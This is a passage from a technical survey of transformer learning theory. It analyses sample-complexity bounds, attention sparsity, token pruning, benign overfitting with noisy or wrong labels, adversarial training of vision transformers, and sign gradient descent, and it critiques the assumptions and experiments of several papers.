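With a query-key error of $\delta=0.4$ and a value error and token noise of 0.05 each, $e^{-0.45}\approx0.638$, and multiplying by $1-0.1$ gives 0.574. The condition reached in the proof leaves out $\varepsilon_S$, so label-relevant tokens must outnumber confusion tokens by $1/0.574\approx1.74$ to 1. The theorem as stated is stricter because it includes $\varepsilon_S$, which is below one half and so pushes the ratio above 3.48. *Transformers and Vision Transformers (ViTs)* (2023), a poster on the same result, puts the ratio above $2e\approx5.4$. The car image, with three wheels for every wing, meets only the first of these three conditions.

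The inverse square in the sample bound comes from sampling error. An average over $N$ images typically differs from its true value by about $1/\sqrt N$, up to a logarithmic factor, while the useful part of the gradient is proportional to $\alpha_*$. The useful part dominates once $1/\sqrt N$ is smaller than $\alpha_*$, which means $N>1/\alpha_*^2$. Ignoring the error terms, reducing $\alpha_*$ from 0.4 to 0.2 quadruples the bound on the number of images and doubles the number of steps. The theorem doesn't specify $C$, so it predicts how the required number of images scales but not the number itself.

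The error terms restrict the theorem more than the scaling suggests. The sample bound is meaningful only when $c(\sigma+\tau)$ is smaller than $\alpha_*$, so images with few relevant patches need a more accurate starting model. With $\sigma+\tau=0.1$, the expression for $T$ stops being valid at 32 patterns, because $0.1\times32/\pi$ exceeds 1. Photographs surely contain more than 32 patterns, so $\sigma$ and $\tau$ would have to be much smaller.

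### What training the attention saves

Li and colleagues prove a second bound for the same network with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ frozen at their starting values. It grows as $\alpha_*^{-4}$, so halving the relevant fraction multiplies the bound by sixteen instead of four.

A rough calculation explains the difference. Only a fraction $\alpha_*$ of the tokens are relevant, and if attention is close to uniform, each of them places only about $\alpha_*$ of its attention on relevant tokens. The useful signal is then of order $\alpha_*^2$, and the number of images needed scales as its inverse square, $\alpha_*^{-4}$. Training the attention brings the share placed on relevant tokens close to 1, so the signal is of order $\alpha_*$ and the number of images scales as $\alpha_*^{-2}$.

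Both bounds give numbers of images that suffice, but fewer might also be enough, so the bounds can't establish that the frozen network needs more. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the comparison fair because they derived both bounds by the same technique. They also loosely call the frozen network a convolutional network, although it still mixes all patches through its initial attention.

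### Why attention becomes sparse

The proof begins with the hidden neurons whose random starting weights respond to one of the two discriminative patterns. Li and colleagues call them lucky neurons and show that they make up a constant fraction of the hidden layer. Some push the output towards +1 and others towards −1. A neuron that responds to wheels and pushes towards "car" receives consistent gradients, so its weights grow along the wheel direction. Neutral patterns appear about equally often with both labels, so their contributions nearly cancel. The values of wheel tokens then grow towards the lucky neurons' weights. The queries and keys of these tokens also grow, through the feedback loop between values and attention.

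Suppose the starting model has no errors. In the car image, a wheel token then gives every wheel a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. The 30 wheels receive $30e/(30e+70)\approx54\%$ of its attention, compared with 30% under uniform attention. When the score for wheels reaches 4, they receive 96%. The score grows more slowly as wheels receive more attention, because the gradient contains a factor for the attention that still goes to other tokens. The score therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Since the softmax exponentiates the score, the ratio of attention on wheels to attention on other tokens grows like a power of the number of steps.

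The formal statement is that every token in every training image ends up with nearly all its attention on label-relevant tokens, which is too strong when images contain confusion tokens. A road patch's attention scores for wheel and wing patches depend only on the patches themselves, so up to token noise they are the same in a car image with 30 wheel patches and 10 wing patches as in an aeroplane image with 10 wheel patches and 30 wing patches. If 99% of the road patch's attention to wheels and wings goes to wheels in the car image, then 92% must go to wheels in the aeroplane image, where wheels are the confusion tokens.

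The conflict arises only when there are confusion tokens. In that case, the mechanism in the proof supports a weaker result, in which wheel patches attend to wheel patches, wing patches attend to wing patches, and attention to neutral patches fades. The model still classifies correctly because the final average over tokens includes 30 that support the correct class and only 10 that support the other.

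### Pruning tokens

Practitioners often speed up vision transformers by discarding some patches, which is called token sparsification or pruning. The theorem suggests that this can also reduce the number of images needed. If 40 of the 60 neutral patches are removed from the car image, the 30 wheel patches make up half of what remains, and $\alpha_*$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Ignoring the error terms, the sample bound falls by 64% and the number of steps by 40%. Discarding especially noisy tokens also helps by lowering $\tau$. The paper's opening summary wrongly states that removing irrelevant tokens reduces $\alpha_*$, but the remark after the theorem correctly states that it increases $\alpha_*$.

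The benefit depends on which patches are removed, since random pruning leaves the average fraction unchanged. Li and colleagues say their sparsity result justifies existing methods that drop the patches with the least attention. Using these methods to reduce the number of training images needed is somewhat problematic, because attention reliably identifies the right patches only after training has made it sparse. A pretrained model whose attention already favours the right patches would avoid this problem.

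### Experiments on artificial data

In their synthetic tests, Li and colleagues used five orthonormal patterns in ten dimensions, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate, and 1,000 hidden neurons. They ran 20 trials for each combination of $\alpha_*$ and $N$, and counted a trial as successful if the test loss fell below 0.001. With 100 tokens per image, the number of images needed for success was almost linear in $\alpha_*^{-2}$. When they froze attention, which removes only about 1% of the trainable parameters, the number was almost linear in $\alpha_*^{-4}$.

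These results match the predicted exponents, though over a narrow range of $\alpha_*$. Half of the tokens were neutral in every run, and label-relevant tokens must outnumber confusion tokens, so $\alpha_*$ could only lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Whenever $\alpha_*$ falls, $\alpha_\#$ rises by the same amount, so some of the extra difficulty at low $\alpha_*$ may come from the smaller margin between label-relevant and confusion tokens.

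Another test varied the starting error $\sigma$ with 30% label-relevant and 20% confusion tokens, and $1/\sqrt N$ fell linearly with $\sigma$, as predicted. The theorem requires a ratio of more than 2 to 1 between these tokens even with no errors, and here it was only 1.5 to 1, so training evidently works in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

To track attention, Li and colleagues trained on 200 images in which 50% of tokens were label-relevant and 5% were confusion tokens. The average attention on label-relevant tokens rose to nearly 1. With so few confusion tokens, this is a mild test of the case in which the formal statement has problems. In a pruning test with 80 training images, removing neutral or noisy tokens lowered the test loss, while removing tokens at random did not. The attention and pruning trends also held with 10, 15 and 20 patterns.

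### Experiments on CIFAR-10

The image experiments used a deeper network, with five blocks, four attention heads in each, skip connections and layer normalisation. Li and colleagues pasted resized CIFAR-10 pictures into photographs of plants from ImageNet, so that each picture covered about 66% of the patches, and treated that share as $\alpha_*$. This measure is crude because it counts the sky around an aeroplane as relevant. They started from a model pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained it on up to 50,000 composites in ten classes.

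Test accuracy rose as they removed more of the plant background and as they added training images. They also measured how many images the network needed to reach 77.5% accuracy, with ten runs per setting, and describe the results as consistent with the theorem. Removing the whole background raises $\alpha_*$ from 0.66 to 1, which should reduce the number of images needed by a factor of 2.3. An inverse square is hard to distinguish from other decreasing curves over such a small range.

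In a second experiment, the network had to distinguish birds from aeroplanes. In the training set of 10,000 images, 90% of the birds but only 10% of the aeroplanes had a plant background, and the rest had a blank one. In the 2,000 test images, half of each class had plants. Accuracy again rose with the amount of background removed. The theorem does not fully explain this gain. Its proof relies on neutral patterns being uncorrelated with the label, but the plants were correlated with it in training, so pruning removed a misleading clue as well as raising $\alpha_*$.

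### What the starting weights already contain

The main assumption concerns the weights before training. It requires three sets of orthonormal vectors $p_j$, $q_j$ and $r_j$, meaning vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other within each set, such that for every pattern

$$\|W_V\mu_j-p_j\|\le\sigma,\qquad \|W_K\mu_j-q_j\|\le\delta,\qquad \|W_Q\mu_j-r_j\|\le\delta$$

with $q_1=r_1$ and $q_2=r_2$. The query-key error $\delta$ can be nearly one half, which is generous. The value error $\sigma$ must shrink in proportion to $1/M$.

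The network therefore starts with a separate direction for every pattern in its values, and training only has to find out which of these features determine the label and amplify them. The two equalities also make wheels attend to wheels and wings to wings from the first step, as in the 54% above. The theorem requires the equalities only for the two patterns that determine the label, so other patterns may start without this advantage. Li and colleagues include the equalities to exclude starts with very little attention on these two patterns, and say that the condition can be relaxed. Independent random query and key matrices would normally violate it, since they map the same pattern to unrelated directions.

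The assumption restricts the data as well. Li and colleagues limit the starting matrices to a norm of 1, so the matrices cannot increase the distance between two patterns. With $\sigma=0.05$, the value vectors of two patterns are at least 1.31 apart, so the patterns themselves must be too. Unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the patterns must be almost orthogonal, which is easy to arrange in synthetic data but doubtful for patches of photographs.

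Li and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that, in practice, a vision transformer's initial weights often come from a pretrained model. In that case, $N$ counts only the images for the new task, not those used in pretraining. Their bird and aeroplane experiment offers indirect support. Starting from a model pretrained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 gave better test accuracy than starting from one pretrained on 500 images from each of eight CIFAR-10 classes. They did not measure $\sigma$ or $\delta$ in either model, so the experiment shows that a better start helps, but not that pretrained weights satisfy the assumption.

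Trockman and Kolter (2023) give more direct evidence in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*. They inspected the weights of pretrained transformers and found that the product of the query and key weights is close to the identity matrix. The attention score between two tokens is then roughly their inner product, so patches with the same pattern attend to each other, much as the assumption requires. When they initialized transformers this way without any pretraining, and used a similar rule for the value weights, accuracy rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 4% on ImageNet.

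The evidence on values is less favourable. Trockman and Kolter found that the product of the value weights and the projection that follows them is close to the *negative* identity. This is harmless in the basic model, because orthonormal vectors remain orthonormal when their signs are flipped. But real vision transformers have skip connections, which add each token to its attention output. Li and colleagues' sketch of an extension to this case requires $(W_V+I)\mu_j$ to be close to $p_j$. If $W_V$ were exactly the negative identity, $(W_V+I)\mu_j$ would be zero for every pattern, and the assumption would fail.

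Later work removes the need for a prepared initialization by simplifying other parts of the problem. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start with all weights at zero, but they use attention that depends only on position and merge the key and query matrices into one. They also train on the population loss, which averages over the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample, so their result doesn't bound the number of images needed.

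## When attention can fit noisy training data and still generalise

The background patterns in the previous section recurred, so the network had little to memorise. When the noise tokens are fresh and random, memorising them competes with learning the signal, and the outcome depends largely on how fast gradient descent does each.

### The race between signal and noise

As in the first section, a training example changes the value $v_a=x_a^\top W_Vw_O$ of each of its tokens in proportion to the token's squared length and the attention on it. Early in training, each of the $M$ tokens gets about $1/M$ of the attention, and the loss factor $g$ is about one half for every example.

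With two equally common labels, each with its own signal vector, about $N/2$ of the $N$ training examples contain a given signal, and they all push its value in the same direction. A given noise token occurs in only one example. Since gradient descent averages over all $N$ examples, one step changes the two values by about

$$|\Delta v_{\text{signal}}|\approx\frac{\eta\|w_O\|^2}{2M}\cdot\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{2},\qquad |\Delta v_{\text{noise}}|\approx\frac{\eta\|w_O\|^2}{2M}\cdot\frac{\sigma_p^2d}{N}$$

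The signal's value grows $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2/2$ times as fast as the noise's. If the signal is one fifth as long as a noise token, this ratio is 2 with 100 examples and 1/2 with 25. If both labels share one signal vector and differ only in its sign, all $N$ examples contribute to the same direction and the ratio is $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The theorems ignore such constant factors.

Whichever of signal and noise the network learns more slowly does not catch up later, because the gradient fades as the training loss falls. Suppose there are two tokens, attention stays uniform and noise grows ten times as fast as signal. A training loss of 0.01 requires an output of about 4.6, of which the signal supplies only about 0.42 and the memorised noise supplies the rest. A new image lacks that noise, so the output is typically about 0.42 and the loss about 0.5, compared with 0.69 for a network that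 always outputs zero.

The factor $N$ appears because gradient descent's updates depend on the size of the gradient. Sign gradient descent uses only the gradient's sign, so the race changes, as the next section explains.

### Three phases from a random start

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this race in the transformer from the first section. They train the query, key and value matrices from small Gaussian random values, and every training label is correct. In both theorems, gradient descent reaches any small target training loss $\epsilon$. If $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above some constant, the test loss is close to zero, which they call benign overfitting. If it is below some smaller constant, the test loss stays above a fixed positive level, which they call harmful overfitting. Both theorems require token vectors and attention matrices with very large dimensions.

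The difficulty in the proof is that attention changes during the race. The ratio of the two speeds is really

$$\frac{N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2}{2}\times\frac{\text{attention on the signal}}{\text{attention on the noise token}}$$

Suppose an image has two tokens and the first factor is 2. Under uniform attention the signal token's value grows twice as fast as the noise token's, but once the signal token has 90% of the attention, its value grows 18 times as fast. The feedback loop between values and attention can therefore widen an early lead, whether signal or noise holds it. If the first factor is one half and the noise token gets 90% of the attention, the noise token's value grows 18 times as fast as the signal token's.

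Jiang and colleagues analyse this loop in three phases, described here for the benign case.

1. The signal's value grows from its random starting point until it is at least $3M$ times as large as any noise value. The initial weights are small enough for this to happen while attention is still close to uniform.
2. The outputs are still small, so $g$ stays near one half and the signal's value grows linearly with time. Attention scores change in proportion to the lead in values, and adding up a linearly growing lead gives a quadratic total. The ratio of attention on the signal to attention on noise therefore grows at least like the square of the time spent in this phase. By the end, nearly all attention in the training images is on the signal.
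3. As the loss falls, $g$ shrinks and the signal's value grows only logarithmically. It reaches about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which is enough for a training loss of $\epsilon$.

Training takes on the order of $1/(\eta\,\epsilon\,\|\mu\|^2\|w_O\|^2)$ steps in the benign case and $N/(\eta\,\epsilon\,\sigma_p^2d\,\|w_O\|^2)$ in the harmful case. Each count is the inverse of the rate at which the model learns the dominant component (signal in the benign case, noise in the harmful case), multiplied by $1/\epsilon$ for the slow final phase.

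The sparse attention does not fully carry over to new images. Training has not adjusted the query of a new noise token, so the token has no particular tendency to attend to the signal. But the values have learned the signal, and Jiang and colleagues prove that the output on a new image still grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The theorem on harmful overfitting is about the test loss, which penalises even correct predictions if the output is small. In the ten-to-one example above, suppose there are 20 training images with 1,024 coordinates per token. Small overlaps between new and memorised noise shift the output of 0.42 by about 0.58 in either direction, and about three quarters of the new predictions are correct. With 100,000 coordinates, the shift is only about 0.06, so almost every prediction is correct, but the loss is still about 0.5. A high test loss in very high dimension is therefore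 weak evidence of a high error rate.

Jiang and colleagues also compare their threshold with Cao and colleagues' earlier one for convolutional networks, which is $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ with $q$ above 2. With an SNR of 0.1 and $q=3$, the convolutional network needs 1,000 examples and the transformer 100, ignoring constants. Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage of transformers, but the activation function probably explains much of the difference. The convolutional network raises its inner products to the power $q$, so a weakly learned feature grows very slowly, whereas token values enter the transformer's output linearly.

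### Where the simulated boundary lies

In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues trained on 2 to 20 examples with an SNR between 0.16 and 15.6. They stopped each run at a training loss of 0.01 and measured the test loss on 100 new examples. The boundary between test losses above and below 0.2 closely followed the curve $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=1000$.

That constant looks far from 1 mainly because they define the SNR using the short noise tokens. Each example also has one much longer noise token, with a standard deviation of 4 per coordinate instead of 0.2. Memorisation works mainly through this long token, because values grow with squared length. Measured against that token, which is 20 times as long, the boundary is at $1000/20^2=2.5$, close to the value expected from the simple race.

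The constant in the proof is much larger. The formula for the length of the first phase makes sense only if $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeds $1500M^3$, which is about six million for the 16 tokens in the simulation. The theorem gives the right combination of $N$ and SNR but not the value at which the boundary falls in practice.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a network with two attention layers on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with random noise added around the edges. The test loss fell as they increased the number of images from 3,000 to 8,400 and as they made the digits stronger relative to the noise. Both trends are in the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't closely test the exponent, because SNR here is the ratio of the scaling factors applied to the picture and the noise, not a ratio of vector lengths.

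### Fitting wrong labels in two steps

When every label is correct, a network that learns the signal fits the training set without memorising anything. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, argue that a real test of benign overfitting needs some wrong labels, because then the network has to memorise in order to fit all of them. They flip each label with a small probability and study the model

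$$f(X)=v^\top X^\top\operatorname{softmax}(Xp)$$

A single vector $p$ scores the tokens, and the head $v$ gives each token its value. Gradient descent trains both, starting from zero. Magen and colleagues prove that two steps are enough for the model to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still have an error close to zero on new, correctly labelled examples. The SNR has to be at least a constant times $1/\sqrt N$, which is again a condition on $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$.

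Their experiment uses 200 examples with two tokens each, 5% wrong labels, noise tokens of length about 200 and a signal of length 30, so $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=4.5$. All values start at zero, so the first step changes only the head. After that step, the signal in a correctly labelled example contributes about 1.27 to the output in the direction of the label, and the example's own noise token adds 0.63. For a mislabelled example, the signal contributes −1.27 and the noise 0.63, so the network predicts the true class rather than the given label.

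At the second step, the mislabelled examples have larger losses, and each contributes about five times as much to the weight update as a correctly labelled one. The vector $p$ moves towards their noise tokens. These tokens are nearly at right angles to one another, so $p$ can move towards each almost independently. With the numbers above, about 95% of a mislabelled example's attention then goes to its own noise token, while a little more than half of a correctly labelled example's attention stays on the signal. New examples contain none of the memorised tokens, so about half of their attention also stays on the signal, and the network classifies them correctly.

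Two steps suffice only because the theorem sets the step size to within 2% of a particular value. With a smaller step size, Magen and colleagues saw the same sequence take about 150 steps. In a broader simulation with five tokens and 10% wrong labels, the boundary between high and low test accuracy followed $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=2.1$. This is close to the 2.5 obtained above for Jiang and colleagues, although the two groups measured different things.

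To study longer training, Magen and colleagues analyse the weights that classify all training examples with the largest possible margin under a limit on their size. Gradient descent with weight decay, which keeps weights small, roughly favours such solutions. They prove that these weights overfit benignly when the SNR is above a constant times $1/\sqrt N$. Below a smaller constant times $1/\sqrt N$, with two tokens per example, the weights still fit the training set but misclassify at least 1/16 of correctly labelled test examples. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' theorem on harmful overfitting, this result bounds the error rate itself, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches these weights.

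### Fitting wrong labels with attention alone

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, fix the head and train only the attention's merged key-query matrix and query vector. The head already gives the signals for the two classes values of opposite sign. Each example has one token with a strong signal for its true class and a "confusing" token with a weak signal for the other class. The remaining tokens contain either a weak signal for the true class or only noise. All tokens contain Gaussian noise, which can overlap with the signal.

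The network can then fit a wrong label only by moving attention away from the strong token, ideally to the confusing one. Gradients from the correctly labelled majority push attention towards the signal, while each mislabelled example's gradient pushes attention away from its own strong token, which the network can distinguish by its noise. The balance between these effects again depends on $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$.

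When $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large, signal learning dominates. Sakamoto and Sato prove that at some point in training, the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and none of the mislabelled ones, with low test error, which they call "not overfitting". When $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is small, memorisation dominates and the network fits every label. Its test error also eventually becomes low, but the signal's attention score grows only like $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching a useful score therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $\exp(1/(N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2))$. If $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ drops from 0.5 to 0.1, this factor rises from about 7 to about 22,000.

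The network memorises the training set long before it generalises. Sakamoto and Sato connect this delay to grokking, the sudden improvement in test accuracy that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data.

The proof of late generalisation also requires $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ above roughly $d^{-1/4}$. Since $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ must be well below $1/N$ in this case, the dimension $d$ must be well above $N^4$, or 160,000 for 20 examples. If $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is far below $d^{-1/2}$, Sakamoto and Sato expect harmful overfitting, because chance overlaps between noise vectors outweigh the signal. Their theorem doesn't cover the range between $d^{-1/2}$ and $d^{-1/4}$.

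They found all three outcomes in simulations with 20 examples, of which 20% had wrong labels:

| $d$ | Signal length | $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 100% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 100% |

The outcomes follow the predicted order. But the benign case in the middle row has a dimension far below 160,000 and an $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ above 1, so it does not meet the theorem's conditions.

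Sakamoto and Sato also retrained the last attention layer of pretrained image and language models with 10% wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the training loss rose from 0.00 with 20 examples to 0.12 with 1,000, while test accuracy stayed near 95%. This fits the theory, in which more examples make the network less likely to memorise wrong labels. On AG-news, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the training loss stayed at zero and test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% as the training set grew. They classify this as harmful overfitting. The result is hard to reconcile with a threshold in $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, since more data should favour the signal.

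### Why the thresholds differ

In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) aim to extend the analysis of Jiang and colleagues to flipped labels and to noise that can overlap with the signal. They obtain the same threshold. Above it, their bound on the test error approaches the flip rate $\alpha$. Below it, the test loss is at least 0.48 when $\alpha=0$. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.69, so this bound does not rule out fairly accurate predictions below the threshold.

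The paper's data definition undermines its result on flipped labels. The signal token is set to match the observed label, after the flip, so the two always agree and no training example is really mislabelled. The theorem as written therefore doesn't show that a transformer can fit wrong labels and still generalise. The paper also describes the head as trainable but gives update rules only for the query, key and value matrices. In its simulations, higher flip rates raised the constant at the boundary without changing the boundary's shape.

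| Analysis | Trained weights | Wrong labels | Large $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Small $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Query, key, value | No | Low test loss | High test loss |
| Magen and colleagues, two steps | Attention vector, head | Yes | Fits all labels, low test error | No result |
| Magen and colleagues, largest margin | Attention vector, head | Yes | Fits all labels, low test error | Fits all labels, test error at least 1/16 |
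| Sakamoto and Sato | Attention only | Yes | Leaves wrong labels unfitted, low test error | Fits all labels, low test error after very long training |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Query, key, value | Intended | Test error near the flip rate | High test loss |

Magen and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Sakamoto and Sato about wrong labels above the threshold because the two groups train different weights. A trainable head can give a mislabelled example's noise token whatever value fits its label, so the network can memorise the example while it learns the signal. With a fixed head, the noise token has little value and the confusing token has only a weak one, so the network can memorise the example only through attention, where strong signal learning overrides memorisation.

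The fixed head also helps to explain why Sakamoto and Sato can prove good generalisation below the threshold, where Jiang and colleagues prove a high test loss. Sakamoto and Sato's head distinguishes the two classes before training starts, so the network only has to learn which tokens to attend to. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the values must learn the signal too, but they learn little more once the training loss is small, because the gradient is then small as well. Sakamoto and Sato also allow exponentially many steps and count wrong predictions, a more lenient measure than the loss.

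### Training on adversarial examples

A small, deliberate change to an image can make a network misclassify it. To defend against this, adversarial training finds the most damaging change to each training example at every step, within a fixed size limit, and trains the network on the altered example. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial training to the model of Jiang and colleagues, where the adversary may move every token by a distance of up to $\tau$.

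If the perturbation budget $\tau$ is at most of order $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the number of columns in the query and key matrices, training proceeds much as it does without an adversary. Attention learns to find the signal, and the threshold is still $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ of order 1. With a larger budget, up to order $\|\mu\|$, the perturbations cancel the updates that would separate signal from noise in the attention scores, so attention stays nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. Zhang, Ding and colleagues still prove benign overfitting, but their result requires $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ of order $1/\epsilon$ and $M$ times as many training steps.

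In both cases the training loss on altered examples reaches $\epsilon$, and the error on altered test examples is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

with an unspecified constant $C$. Setting $\tau=0$ gives the bound for unaltered images.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues also prove that no classifier can have an error below 25% on altered examples once $\tau$ reaches $\|\mu\|$, and describe their range of budgets as almost tight. The true limit is lower, because the two signal vectors are at right angles and their midpoint is only $0.71\,\|\mu\|$ from each. An adversary with that budget can move both signals to the midpoint, which makes the classes indistinguishable and forces an error of at least 50%. So the formula cannot hold up to $\tau=\|\mu\|$, and the theorem is correct only if the constant hidden in "order $\|\mu\|$" is small enough.

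Uniform attention lowers the limit further, because the adversary can use every token to shift the output. With 16 tokens, a linear model that weights them equally can withstand a budget of only about 4% of the signal's length. The theorem treats the number of tokens as a constant, so its conditions do not reflect this reduction.

The simulations used 16 tokens, up to 22 training examples and a base budget of 5% of the signal's length. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that accuracy on both unaltered and altered test examples changed sharply along a curve of constant $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. They report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), with noise added to the images to control the SNR, and with both simplified and full-sized vision transformers.

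## Training with sign gradient descent: fast fitting, poor test loss

Practitioners mostly train transformers with Adam and rarely with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the step of each weight separately, which changes how fast the model learns signal relative to noise. Because Adam is difficult to analyse, Bingrui Li and colleagues (a different group from Hongkang Li's) study a simpler optimiser, sign gradient descent (SignGD). They prove that on very noisy data, SignGD fits the training set quickly by memorising noise, while the test loss stays high.

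### Why SignGD stands in for Adam

SignGD takes only the direction of each step from the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount $\eta$:

$$w^{(t+1)}=w^{(t)}-\eta\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_w L(w^{(t)})\big)$$

Sign gradient descent moves a weight with a gradient of 5 and a weight with a gradient of 0.0001 by the same amount. Some writers mistakenly call the method "symbolic gradient descent", though it involves no symbolic algebra. The phrase also appears in an appendix by Li and colleagues, probably because Chinese has one word for both "sign" and "symbol".

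Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of the gradient $g$ and $u$ of its square. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its step is $\eta\,m/\sqrt u$. Two settings, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, control how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. If both are zero, $m=g$ and $u=g^2$, so the step becomes $\eta\,g/|g|$, which is the SignGD step.

In practice $\beta_1$ is usually about 0.9 and $\beta_2$ is 0.99 or higher, so the case for SignGD as a stand-in for Adam has to rest on experiments. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, trained models with larger and larger batches, up to the entire training set. On their language tasks, Adam's lead over gradient descent did not shrink as the randomness from batch sampling disappeared. SignGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates, closed most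 of the gap with full batches but could do worse than plain stochastic gradient descent with small ones. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, trained more than 1,300 language models and found that sign-based methods with momentum consistently trailed Adam, even after careful tuning.

### Sparse noise and a two-token transformer

The data follow the signal-and-noise model of the first section, with two tokens per example. One token is $y\mu$, where $\mu=(1,0,\dots,0)$ and the label $y$ is always correct. The other is a noise token $\xi$ with only $s$ non-zero coordinates, chosen at random from all but the first. Each non-zero coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. This sparse model comes from *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which used a version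 of it to compare Adam with gradient descent in convolutional networks.

Sparsity matters because SignGD treats each coordinate separately, so the result depends on how a vector is spread over the coordinates as well as its length. If the dimension $d$ is large enough, the noise tokens of different examples share no coordinates. Each noise coordinate then gets its gradient from a single example, so the sign updates are easy to calculate.

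The network has one softmax attention layer, with separate query and key matrices of $m_k$ neurons each, and a fixed linear head. All trained weights start as Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The value weights affect the output only through one vector $v$, which is the average of the $m_v$ value neurons that vote for +1 minus the average of the $m_v$ that vote for −1. Multiplied by the label, so that a positive number means a correct prediction, the output is

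$$y\,f(X)=(s_{\mu\mu}+s_{\xi\mu})\,\langle v,\mu\rangle+(s_{\mu\xi}+s_{\xi\xi})\,\langle v,y\xi\rangle$$

Here $s_{\xi\mu}$ is the attention that the noise token gives to the signal token, and the other three follow the same pattern. The two inner products are the signal's value and the noise token's value. Training can fit an example by increasing either one.

### The race under sign updates

In one simulation, Li and colleagues use $d=2{,}000$ coordinates, $n=20$ training examples and $s=80$ non-zero noise coordinates. The signal has length 1 and the noise tokens have length about 2, so $\sigma_p\approx0.224$.

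By the previous section's calculation, the signal's value grows under gradient descent in proportion to $\|\mu\|^2=1$, and a noise token's value grows in proportion to $\|\xi\|^2/n=4/20=0.2$. The ratio is $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=5$, so the signal's value grows 5 times as fast.

Under SignGD, every coordinate of $v$ moves the same distance. The signal has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 1. The noise token has 80, and $v$ moves in the helpful direction on all of them, so the noise token's value grows in proportion to the sum of its absolute entries:

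$$\|\xi\|_1\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_p\,s\approx14.3$$

The noise now wins by 14 to 1.

The balance has shifted by a factor of about 71. Gradient descent averages over 20 examples, and only one of them contributes to the gradient on a given noise coordinate, so that gradient is divided by 20. Taking the sign removes this division, which accounts for a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from replacing the squared length, 4, with the sum of absolute entries, 14.3. SignGD moves the signal weight and a typical noise weight equally far, even though the gradient on the noise weight is more than 100 times smaller.

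For vectors of the same length, the sum of absolute entries is larger when the vector is spread over more coordinates. If the signal had the same length but were spread evenly over 80 coordinates, its sum would be 8.9, and the noise's sum would be only 1.6 times as large. Much of the effect therefore depends on the theorem's assumption that the signal is confined to very few coordinates.

The 14 to 1 ratio also assumes that noise tokens don't overlap. At $d=2{,}000$ they do: more than half of each token's noise coordinates also occur in at least one other example, and different examples can require updates of opposite sign. Allowing for this reduces the noise's advantage to about 12 to 1. With 2,000 examples in the same dimension, about 80 would share each coordinate, and the noise's advantage would fall to about 1.6 to 1. More data can help SignGD only through these overlaps, whereas under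 gradient descent the signal's advantage grows in proportion to the number of examples.

### Four stages of training

Li and colleagues follow the attention layer by tracking four kinds of inner product for each neuron. The query signal and key signal are the inner products of the neuron's query and key weights with $\mu$, and the query noise and key noise are the inner products of those weights with each $y_i\xi_i$. Without overlaps, the signal products change by exactly $\eta$ at every step and the noise products by $\eta\|\xi_i\|_1$, so the analysis only has to determine the direction of each change.

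The different speeds explain the order of events. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the simulated setting gives these typical sizes:

| Quantity | Size at the start | Change per step | Steps to outgrow the start | Stage in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise token's value | 0.0014 | 0.0029 | 0.5 | I: steps 0–2 |
| Query and key noise | 0.0045 | 0.0014 | 3 | II: steps 2–10 |
| Query and key signal | 0.0022 | 0.0001 | 22 | III: steps 10–40 |

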